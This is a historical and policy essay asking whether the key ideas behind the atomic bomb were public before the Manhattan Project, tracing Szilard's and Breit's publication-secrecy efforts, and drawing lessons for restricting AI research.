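# Open publication of scientific breakthroughs before the engineering begins, and what it means for controlling AI research

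## The claim and how it can be tested

Scientists and policy analysts have argued in various forms since 1945 that the ideas behind a transformative technology usually reach the open literature before anyone starts a large project to build it. The open literature is everything that anyone may read, including journals, preprints, conference papers and published patents. If the claim is right, secrecy about papers comes too late to contain the ideas. The leading example is the atomic bomb. German chemists published the experiment that revealed nuclear fission in January 1939, and the United States made no major commitment to building a weapon until September 1942. People now make the same claim about artificial intelligence (AI), where the alternative to restricting research papers is to guard things such as finished models, computing power and engineering know-how.

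Scientists on the American bomb project made an early version of this claim to the Secretary of War in June 1945. Their *Franck Report* said that the fundamental facts of nuclear power were common knowledge, that Russian scientists had understood them well in 1940, and that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* makes a similar claim about AI. It says the leading companies probably don't have much "secret sauce", because models anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones, even though their makers have less computing power and worse data.

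Arguments of this kind conflate three claims, any of which can be false while the others are true. *Visibility* is the claim that the key ideas were public before the engineering sprint. A key idea is a scientific or technical insight without which nobody could have built the technology in the form it took, and an engineering sprint is a concentrated, heavily funded project to turn known ideas into a working system within a few years. *Recognition* is the claim that readers of those ideas understood their significance. *Control* is the practical conclusion that restricting papers would have achieved little.

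People can fail to recognize the practical importance of a breakthrough even when it is published and widely discussed. In August 1945 the US government released an official account of its bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. In the chapter *Statement of the Problem*, Smyth, a physicist, recalls that so many people spoke publicly about the energy in uranium during 1939 and 1940 that "U-235" became a byword for great things to come. Many scientists nevertheless felt instinctively that atomic power might never arrive. A well-informed reader could still conclude, despite the published facts and excited newspaper coverage, that there was nothing to build.

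The visibility claim supports the control claim less than it seems to. Physicists were able to publish an idea because nobody stopped them, but that doesn't show that stopping them would have been pointless. The control claim can also be true where the visibility claim is false, because another group may independently rediscover a withheld result or steal it. In the Redwood Research argument, for example, downloadable models could be close behind because the ideas were in papers, because their makers rediscovered them, or because employees talked. All three would weaken the case for secrecy, but only the first is evidence that the ideas were public.

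Testing the claim also depends on what counts as "little", because a delay that is useless for one purpose may be very valuable for another. The *Franck Report* argued that a few years of secrecy would not protect against an arms race, but it also said that, if the race was inevitable, the United States had every reason to delay its start for as long as possible.

### What papers carry and what they leave out

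The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that very talented individuals can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. He treats them as the ends of a continuum. The bomb took an enormous amount of grind. About two thirds of the money for the American Manhattan Project went on constructing facilities, while all the scientific work, theoretical and practical, came to 8 percent of the cost. Ord warns that this does not mean the science was easy, because elite scientists were scarce and no country could have found many more of them during the war at any price.

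Papers can give a rival insight, but they can't supply uranium, factories or paid staff. Most of the requirements that Dennis lists for a would-be nuclear power in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* are things that papers can't supply, such as processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and a place to test. Restricting papers can therefore delay a rival only where the rival lacks insight.

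Some insight never gets into papers. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) calls this "tacit knowledge" and defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) describes a measurement on sapphire crystals that Russian physicists made and Western laboratories needed some twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge. The Russians hung the crystal from a greased silk thread, and the right way to do this was too subtle to describe. Western physicists succeeded after an exchange of visits between Moscow and Glasgow. Collins's definition also covers knowledge that scientists could have written down but didn't, which a more detailed paper could have included.

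Even physicists can misjudge how much engineering remains after a scientific breakthrough. According to an article in The Independent on research by MacKenzie and Spinardi, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi's paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), argues from designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is so crucial to weapons work that the world could partly lose the ability to make the bomb if a generation of designers had no successors.

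Feasibility knowledge, at the opposite extreme, is the knowledge that something can be done, but not how. Ord describes it as a single bit of information, and an important one, because a government is reluctant to fund a project that it doubts will ever pay off. The destruction of Hiroshima removed that doubt for everybody, and the Soviet Union scaled up its programme immediately afterwards. The *Franck Report* had foreseen this effect. It had given up on hiding the basic science, but still saw a benefit in leaving rivals to guess, "without definite knowledge that the 'thing does work'". A ban on papers does not keep this kind of secret if the holder then demonstrates the result in public.

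### Nuclear physics and AI in brief

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight. Only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium-235 nucleus into two large fragments, a process called fission. Each fission releases much energy and, on average, between one and three new neutrons, which may split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission causes more than one other, the number of fissions grows exponentially. If each causes two, 67 doublings turn one fission into more than 10<sup>20</sup>. Too many neutrons escape from a small lump, so the reaction sustains itself only above a certain quantity of material, the critical mass. A bomb keeps its material below the critical mass and then brings it together very fast.

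Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones do. A moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, slows neutrons enough for a reactor to run a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium. A bomb needs purer material. One option is to separate out the uranium-235, which is laborious because the isotopes are chemically identical; by Ord's figures, the separation plants took about half of the Manhattan Project's budget. The other is to let uranium-238 absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn into plutonium, which also undergoes fission and which chemists can extract because it is a different element. A plutonium bomb needs a more difficult design, implosion, in which shaped explosive charges squeeze the metal inwards.

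The model behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers, called the model weights, which training adjusts step by step on a mass of data. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. An algorithmic insight is an idea about how to design or train the system, such as the transformer, a network design that language models use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, also counts working know-how as algorithmic insight. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the compute a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is a gain of roughly threefold a year, on top of fivefold yearly growth in the training compute of frontier models. A stolen weight file can be used immediately, while an insight is useful only to people with the compute,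 data and engineers to apply it, though they can use it again in every later model.

### Sorting the key ideas of a historical case

A historian can test the claim on a past technology by listing its key ideas, finding when each was first published openly and when the sprint began, and classifying each idea.

| Class | What happened | Example from the atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Public before | The finders published before the sprint began | Fission |
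| Secret but rediscovered | A finder withheld the idea and others reached it without access | The neutron chain reaction |
| Secret until use | Nobody published the idea before the technology was in use | Implosion |

Each of these steps involves a judgement that can change the result. For example, the sprint could be dated from October 1939, when the United States set up a Uranium Committee, but Ord counts major commitment from September 1942. The three years after that date cost $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times the $15 million spent in the three years before. American physicists published the creation of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, in 1940, so that paper came before the sprint only if the later date is used. Since a sprint is by definition heavily funded, 1942 is the better choice, but it also favours the claim.

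The chain reaction is also hard to classify. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea in 1933 and kept it quiet, and a French team published on it in the spring of 1939, well before the sprint. It could therefore go under "public before", but that would obscure the most useful thing about the case, which is that Szilard tried to withhold the idea and we can see how long that lasted. How fast others rediscover a secret depends heavily on what else is already in print. Ord counts only two people who had the idea in the six years before the news of fission, and three who reached it independently within about a week afterwards.

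The label "secret until use" describes only the open literature, not what spies learned. Soviet intelligence, for example, had heard of implosion before the first bomb fell. An idea in this class is evidence against visibility. Whether it is also evidence against control depends on whether rivals got it some other way.

The word "key" is also ambiguous, because an idea can be essential to the version engineers built without being essential to the technology. Implosion was essential to one form of the atomic bomb, but a uranium bomb doesn't need it and can instead use a device like a gun barrel to fire one piece of uranium at another. This matters for control because withholding such an idea might only push a rival onto another route.

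### Two biases in any such list

Secrets that people kept well are missing from the list, and this selection bias makes breakthroughs look more visible than they are. The Smyth Report is an example. Smyth warns in his preface that secrecy requirements affected the report's detail and emphasis, and that he omitted many interesting developments. Implosion was one of them. Anyone who used the report in 1945 to list the key ideas of the bomb would have missed one of the hardest and thought the record more open than it was. Later archives filled this gap, but if the only person with an idea said nothing and nobody built the technology, there is no case to study.

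The other bias is hindsight, because a paper's importance is easy to see once the technology exists. Smyth judged in 1945, knowing which of the suggested paths had worked, that all the prerequisites for a serious attack on the problem of the bomb had been at hand in 1940. Nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared by December 1939. But he also writes that the information available to readers at the time was full of gaps and inaccuracies, that physicists of equal ability made conflicting predictions in 1940, and that no one knew whether the conditions for an explosion were achievable.

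Fission has the same problem one step earlier. Ord calls the idea "obvious in retrospect", yet physicists and chemists missed it for four years while producing the effect in their own laboratories. The chemist Ida Noddack had proposed it in print in 1934, though without proof. Dating the publication of fission to 1934 rather than 1939 is defensible on visibility alone, but not on recognition, because hardly anyone took up her suggestion. The best protection against hindsight is to judge recognition only from documents written before the outcome (letters, funding requests, secret memoranda) and to give much less weight to what participants later said about how obvious it had been.

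In hindsight, it is also easy to miss the papers that led nowhere. A list made by tracing successful technologies back to their sources will always contain sources, but it doesn't show how many equally promising papers a reader would have had to follow up to pick the right ones.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Archival history can establish the order of events and often the motives, so it provides strong evidence about visibility and fairly good evidence about recognition. Its evidence about control is weak, because archives record only what happened and the question is what would have happened otherwise. The atomic bomb is a better case than most because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted to build one, which Ord calls something of a natural experiment. Historians can compare programmes that had a given idea with programmes that lacked it, but the programmes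 also differed in money, staff and political backing. Ord also warns against fitting one's expectations to a single case.

Statistical studies can estimate an average effect across many inventions or models. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 language models that separates the contributions of compute, algorithmic progress shared across the field, and advantages specific to one company. A company-specific advantage could come from a secret idea, but it could as easily come from better data or staff, and these are hard to tell apart with a regression on performance figures. Averages are also a poor guide to the rare, transformative ideas that a censor would most want to catch.

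In a reconstruction experiment, outsiders try to work out a secret from open sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the best known, the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of the subject, to design a credible weapon without classified information. This comes closest to a direct test of what the open literature makes possible. But the participants already knew that the bomb worked and that someone thought the problem worth their time, so the experiment doesn't test whether they could have established feasibility or recognized the problem's importance themselves. It also ended with a design on paper, which left all the engineering work of building the weapon undone.

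Publication dates in AI are easy to find, often to the day, but the evidence suffers from selection bias. The bias is worst for recent work because no archive has opened and a company withholding a good idea has no reason to tell historians about it. Formal models of withholding can at least identify which quantities would matter, such as the time to rediscovery, but researchers still have to measure them.

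## What was published and withheld on the way to the atomic bomb

The idea of an atomic bomb is much older than any idea of how to build one. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces public discussion of it back to 1903, when the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might lack only a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel before the First World War. But nobody knew what the detonator could be, and in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called talk of using atomic energy with the knowledge then available "moonshine". Physicists could break up light nuclei by firing particles at them, but so few particles hit their target that the machines used far more energy than the reactions released.

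According to Bernstein's *Leo Szilard* (1987), Szilard thought of a way round this in September 1933. An element that gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, but he knew of no such element. A few months later the French physicists Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie published their discovery of artificial radioactivity, having made a stable element radioactive by bombarding it. A chain reaction now seemed much closer, and Szilard decided to devote himself to nuclear physics and look for the right element.

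In 1934 Szilard patented the chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, which the law allowed for weapons. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reads this as an attempt to control what others did with the idea. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, also a historian, told the researcher Katja Grace that Szilard mainly wanted the British authorities to notice the idea and pay for research on it. Grace later wrote a longer study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's summary, *New report* (2015), leaves his motive open and concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

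Keeping the patent secret withheld less than its subject suggests. Wellerstein explains that its content was conditional: a chain reaction could follow if some nuclear process took in one neutron and gave out more than one. Szilard imagined something like artificial radioactivity rather than fission, he had no experiments to support him, and much of the detail was wrong. British physicists correctly thought his mechanisms unworkable. A rival who stole the patent in 1935 would have learned what kind of process to look for, but not which process would work.

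In 1935 Szilard went beyond patents and suggested to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. His colleagues found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Szilard recalls in *America 1938 through November 1940* that by the end of 1938 he had lost faith in the chain reaction. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal by telegram.

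### Szilard's secrecy scheme of 1939

Hahn published almost at once, although Ord says that the Nazi regime worried him. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, the physicists who worked out what had happened to the uranium, followed with two papers for the journal *Nature*. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*, one explained the reaction and the other reported an experiment that confirmed it. Physicists then needed to find out whether a splitting nucleus releases neutrons and, if so, whether it releases enough for a chain reaction.

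Szilard was in New York without a job. He wanted to do the experiment quickly and keep the answer from Germany. He first tried to win over Enrico Fermi, a Nobel laureate who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy. Their colleague Isidor Rabi passed on Fermi's reply, which was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. Szilard later thought that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

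On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few that could do the experiment. He warned that spare neutrons might make extremely dangerous bombs possible and that perhaps physicists should prevent publication. But the letter was hard to act on, since he added that nobody had decided anything yet and that he was writing only because he might have to send a cable some weeks later. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was. He did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski therefore knew that they had a competitor and had good reason to think he would publish. When no cable came, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea and, as Kowarski later testified, "simply published."

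Their note appeared in *Nature* in the middle of March and reported that fission does release neutrons. The few new neutrons were hard to pick out among the many that the experimenters had fired in. Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was working on the problem, though the French and Fermi both believed that laboratories everywhere were. At Columbia, Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the neutrons in a single afternoon on 3 March, using a gram of radium that Szilard rented with $2,000 borrowed from an inventor friend. Fermi's team found them too. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

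German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, just as the Columbia group finished its papers. The group sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later, Szilard and Teller met Fermi in Washington and argued that the journal should not print them. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted that he was in a minority and agreed to ask for a delay. When they learned of the French note, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that no one had yet published the crucial number of neutrons released by each fission. He also thought that silence would give Columbia leverage over Joliot, since they could read his results but he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took weeks to decide.

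Szilard's friends used those weeks to build the agreement he wanted. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Halban a detailed plan. Authors would still send papers to the journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support, and the organizers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. So did Niels Bohr, who was visiting America, although he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, knew of the plan and could put other authors in touch with its organizers,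 who now needed only the French to agree.

The French team refused, partly because of a mistaken press release. On 24 February Science Service, an American news service, had announced that Richard Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus give off some seconds later and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. On 16 March the service wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's. Around 5 April the French team cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press already had the story. Szilard replied that Roberts's result was harmless and that his group had promised to cooperate. Joliot's final answer was "my opinion is to publish now".

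Smyth gave a slightly different reason in 1945. He thought Joliot had refused because of a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. He probably meant the Roberts group's paper on delayed neutrons, in which case the same result explains the refusal in both accounts. Smyth also named Fermi among the physicists who stimulated early efforts to restrict publication, which is hard to reconcile with Fermi's "Nuts!" Weart's account is more reliable because he worked from the cables and from interviews with the people involved.

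Even so, the French remembered several reasons besides the press release. Joliot had little sympathy with secrecy in principle. His team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They thought nuclear power was a much nearer prospect than a bomb, and that they might struggle to raise money for it if somebody else published first. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Being first mattered a great deal to Joliot. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), Weart says that Joliot and Curie had narrowly missed discovering both the neutron and the positron before they found artificial radioactivity, and that Joliot then danced round the room because this time they were not too late.

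Joliot had so many reasons to refuse that he might well have done so even if Science Service had got its facts right. Weart thinks the scheme very nearly succeeded, which seems to overstate how close it came. He is more persuasive when he suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

At Columbia, Pegram also decided that secrecy was hopeless. He later explained to Szilard that Rabi had visited the University of Illinois and found that a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, already knew the Columbia results. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and pledged him to secrecy. In both Paris and New York, people gave up on secrecy partly because they had wrongly concluded from such signs that the secret was out.

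On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true average is about 2.5, so this figure made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and within weeks some were writing to the British and German governments.

### The results physicists withheld in 1940

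American journals kept publishing nearly everything about fission for another year. French, British and German physicists stopped publishing on the subject when war broke out in September 1939, but the United States was neutral. Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler published their theory that uranium-235 is the isotope that slow neutrons split, and by April 1940 experiments had confirmed this.

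The open literature still had a large gap. It was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer, as Badash and colleagues show, but nuclear physicists supposed that the next generation would build it. They pictured a mass of many tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating a large quantity of uranium-235, nobody had discovered plutonium, and nobody knew for certain whether a reactor would run. The findings that filled this gap came between February and May 1940.

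Szilard had begun work on the reactor the previous summer. In July 1939 he calculated that a chain reaction had a much better chance in uranium and graphite than in uranium and water, which he and Fermi had tried first. He also thought of setting lumps of uranium in a lattice within the graphite instead of mixing the two evenly, an arrangement that Ord describes as efficient enough to work with natural uranium. Early in 1940 he read a new paper by Joliot on uranium and water, and worked out from it that such a system came very close to sustaining a chain reaction. He thought it should succeed with graphite in place of the water. Joliot could not read the paper that Szilard wrote next, which gave Szilard the advantage he had described to Fermi a year before.

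Szilard sent that paper to the *Physical Review* in February 1940 and asked the journal to delay printing it until further notice. Weart presents this as the one act of censorship entirely within Szilard's power. Szilard remembered it more as a threat, and the delayed paper served as both. The government's Uranium Committee had promised $6,000 for graphite in October 1939 and then gone quiet. Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt had led to the committee, now wrote that Szilard would publish unless the government took an interest. The committee met again and asked Szilard to defer publication, and the $6,000 arrived. In April Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium that was already in proof.

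Anderson and Fermi used the graphite to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Carbon seemed the only feasible moderator, but it would be useless unless it absorbed almost no neutrons. They found that it absorbed extremely few. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret and Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram had second thoughts and asked Fermi not to publish. "From that point on, secrecy was on," Szilard recalled. The measurement was less certain than it now seems, and *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) argues that historians have not appreciated how close the Americans came to ruling graphite out.

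At the end of May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238", which argued that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element, now called plutonium, that should itself undergo fission. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of this, and Turner had not realized that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard told Turner that he was keeping his own reactor paper secret, and implied that this was official policy, although no such policy existed. Turner then asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his paper.

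On 15 June the same journal published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first and most essential step in the process Turner had predicted, but McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with the fission problem. Their letter showed that Szilard's personal diplomacy worked only when he heard about a paper in time and could persuade the scientists involved that they had something to hide.

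The fourth finding came from Britain. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, calculated how much separated uranium-235 a bomb would need and found that the amount was small enough to produce. They reported the result to the government in a secret memorandum and never submitted it to a journal.

This kind of bomb also needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones, heat would drive the uranium apart before the reaction could finish. Ord reports that the American programme overlooked this for two years, until the British explained it. Evidently, even good physicists working on the same problem can miss a withheld idea for some time.

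### How Breit's committee made voluntary censorship work

The neptunium letter brought protests from as far away as Britain. By then Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had often discussed secrecy with Szilard and Wigner, had found a better method. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and proposed there that a committee control what American scientific journals published. The council set up a committee for all fields of possible military interest and put Breit in charge of its subcommittee on uranium. He started writing to editors on his own initiative.

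An editor who received a paper that might be sensitive sent it to Breit. He mailed copies to the members of his subcommittee, who included Pegram, Wigner and Harold Urey, and then told the editor whether to print it. The subcommittee approved harmless papers for publication and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

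The arrangement was voluntary, and the government was not involved. When Szilard had raised secrecy at a meeting of the Uranium Committee in April, only an admiral responded, suggesting that the scientists might censor themselves. The scientists did so, and Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful and says it was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists had gone into war work and had few papers to submit.

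According to a review in *Inference* of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, researchers under Glenn Seaborg at Berkeley discovered plutonium in December 1940 and submitted a pair of letters to the *Physical Review*. The details did not appear until after the war. The same journal had published Berkeley's discovery of neptunium only six months before plutonium was discovered.

This attempt worked where Szilard's had failed, though the two designs were similar. Weisskopf's 1939 telegram had already offered dated manuscripts and private circulation, and Tate had already agreed to help. The war is the most convincing explanation for the different outcome. German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army while Breit wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects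 essentially on a war basis". The war had also removed the main competitor. An American who kept quiet in April 1939 risked losing priority to Joliot, but by June 1940 French physicists had published nothing on fission for months. Breit also needed only American editors to agree, whereas the 1939 scheme had required agreement across four countries.

Screening papers at the journals also solved the problem that neptunium had exposed. Physicists could fail to see that a result was dangerous, but nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office, so Breit could still catch it. He also had the backing of the National Academy, which a group of recent immigrants lacked.

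The promise of credit made the system easier to accept. Szilard had told the head of the Uranium Committee that not publishing was a sacrifice for physicists who had yet to make a name, and had suggested supplementing their salaries. Breit's promise of a dated paper and a public acknowledgement was much cheaper. But Joliot had turned down a similar promise in 1939, so credit probably would not have been enough without the war.

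The physicists expected all this to be temporary. Wellerstein describes a gradual change between 1939 and 1943, from individuals withholding their own work, to review by the journals, to government secrecy under civilians, and finally to secrecy under the Army.

### The ideas in order

Weart's article includes what he calls a partial list of the discoveries behind the bomb. The table is based on this list, with additions and corrections from Ord, Grace and Inference.

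| Idea | Who found it and when | What happened to it | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron chain reaction | Szilard, 1933 | Secret patent in 1934, public by spring 1939 | Not in Weart's list. Ord adds that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the idea in 1934 and did not publish either |
| Artificial radioactivity | Joliot and Curie, 1934 | Published | Fermi also produced it in 1934, with neutrons |
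| Fission of uranium | Hahn and Strassmann, explained by Meitner and Frisch, December 1938 | Published from January 1939 | Ord and Grace agree |
| Fission releases neutrons | Paris and Columbia, March 1939 | Published March and April 1939 | Columbia delayed its papers for some weeks |
| More than one neutron per fission | Paris and Columbia, spring 1939 | Published April 1939 | Grace's interview gives the French figure as 3.5 and the accepted one as 2.5 |
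| Uranium-235 is the isotope that matters | Bohr and Wheeler, 1939 | Published | Smyth treats it as newly established in April 1940 |
| A reactor will work with a suitable moderator | Szilard and groups in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, June 1939 to February 1940 | Withheld | Ord adds the lattice layout, July 1939 |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940 | Withheld | Ord says that Soviet physicists published on this in 1940 |
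| Separated uranium-235 can make a bomb | Frisch and Peierls, spring 1940 | Secret memorandum | Ord agrees |
| Reactors can make plutonium for a bomb | Turner, May 1940 | Withheld | Ord dates the same idea in Germany to July 1940 |
| Neptunium | McMillan and Abelson, 1940 | Published June 1940 | In Weart's text but not his list |
| Plutonium itself | Seaborg's team, winter of 1940–41 | Withheld until after the war | Not in Weart's list. Inference says December 1940, Ord early 1941 |

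The sources disagree most about carbon. Weart lists its suitability as unpublished and says that Soviet scientists did not at first consider it seriously. Ord says that the Soviet scientists measured its quality correctly and published the result in the *Physical Review*, but assumed a uniform mixture of uranium and graphite and so concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. If Ord is right, Columbia withheld a figure that was available in print the same year, though the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed.

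MIRI's summary is also misleading about the order of events. MIRI credits Szilard with keeping many sensitive results out of print, but says the effort largely ended when Joliot refused. In Weart's chronology, the results that mattered most for building a bomb came a year after that refusal, and Szilard directly helped withhold three of them: his own reactor paper, the carbon figure and Turner's paper.

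### The sprint that followed

For more than two years after the discovery of fission, the United States spent very little on researching it. The Army and Navy transferred the first $6,000 in February 1940, and Columbia got a contract for $40,000 that November. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then had a budget of several million dollars.

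A secret British study, the MAUD report of July 1941, changed this. It grew out of the work that Frisch and Peierls had begun, and concluded that a bomb was feasible. The chairman of the American committee filed his copy away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, came to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and won over several influential Americans. Wellerstein regards this as the turning point, and doubts that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had much effect on when the bomb was built. The United States therefore committed itself because of a secret report and a personal visit, not because officials had caught up with the published research.

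In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, estimated that the bomb would cost $400 million. By the end of August 1945 the programme had spent $1.83 billion by Ord's count, which includes the Air Force's share. That is about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, though it equalled only nine days of American war spending. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people, excluding several thousand military staff, or about one in every 500 American workers. Conditions were bad and turnover was high, so around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

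Ord breaks the cost down by site. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium-235, took 60 percent of the money, and Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium, took 20 percent. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4 percent. Research and development elsewhere took another 4 percent, and the rest went on special materials, heavy water, overheads, and aircraft and crews.

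Oak Ridge used the idea that Frisch and Peierls had sent to the British government, and Hanford used the idea that Turner had agreed not to publish. About four fifths of the money went to these two sites, whose purpose nobody could have learned from the open literature of 1940.

### How much was public before the sprint

By September 1942, when the sprint began, seven of the twelve ideas in the table were in the open literature, or eight if the Soviet work on graphite counts. The total means little by itself, because it depends on how finely the ideas are divided. The published work included the founding discoveries that uranium splits, that it releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction to be likely, and which isotope is responsible. But the visibility claim is false for the two ideas that made the bomb feasible, which were not in the open literature. The first was that a manageable quantity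 of separated uranium-235 would explode, and the second was that a reactor could produce another explosive that chemists could extract.

The ideas that stayed secret differ from the published ones mainly in date, and were not uniformly more dangerous. Physicists published every experimental discovery in the table made up to the summer of 1939. Of those they made in 1940, they published only neptunium, a few weeks before Breit's system took effect.

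The bomb is therefore weak evidence that key ideas are always public before the engineering begins, but better evidence that scientists will publish them unless something stops them. Szilard's reactor paper, Turner's paper on plutonium and Seaborg's letters had all reached the *Physical Review*, and Fermi would have published the carbon figure if Pegram had not intervened. In peacetime all of this would probably have been in print well before September 1942. The exception is the idea that persuaded the United States to build the bomb, a calculation that Frisch and Peierls never wrote up for a journal.

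## What rival nuclear programmes learned from papers, silence and spies

After physicists began to withhold their results on fission, scientists in every country could still read the papers already published. How they used those papers is the best historical evidence on whether open publication helped rival programmes towards a bomb, and on what those programmes lost when a result stayed secret.

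### The French paper and the first approaches to governments

In Britain, the French estimate of April 1939 led the physicist George Thomson to warn his government and begin experiments with uranium. Weart found that in Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education at the same time as Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth independently wrote to the War Office. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that Harteck told the military that nuclear physics would probably yield an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. The first country to use it, he wrote, would have an "unsurpassable advantage over others". On 29 April, a week after the paper appeared, German scientists met under the Ministry of Education and founded the Uranium Club to coordinate research on fission. Ord says the War Office started a secret project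 immediately afterwards.

Weart tentatively suggests that the French paper also prompted Soviet physicists to write to the Academy of Sciences about uranium at about this time. They included Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project.

There is a strong case that the paper prompted the German groups to write to their government, because two groups are unlikely to have written to different ministries at the same moment without a common prompt. But the paper may only have made them write sooner. The first French note had already shown in March that fission releases neutrons, and a German laboratory could have gone on to count them.

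None of this immediately produced a large programme. British work became serious only in 1940, when the secret memorandum by Frisch and Peierls led the government to set up the committee that wrote the MAUD report. In *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (1990), the physicist Abraham Pais summarizes an interview with Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project and later became Kurchatov's assistant. Golovin said that in autumn 1940 Kurchatov reported to the Academy on the prospects for a chain reaction, but that the scientists knew too little to justify asking the government for major funding.

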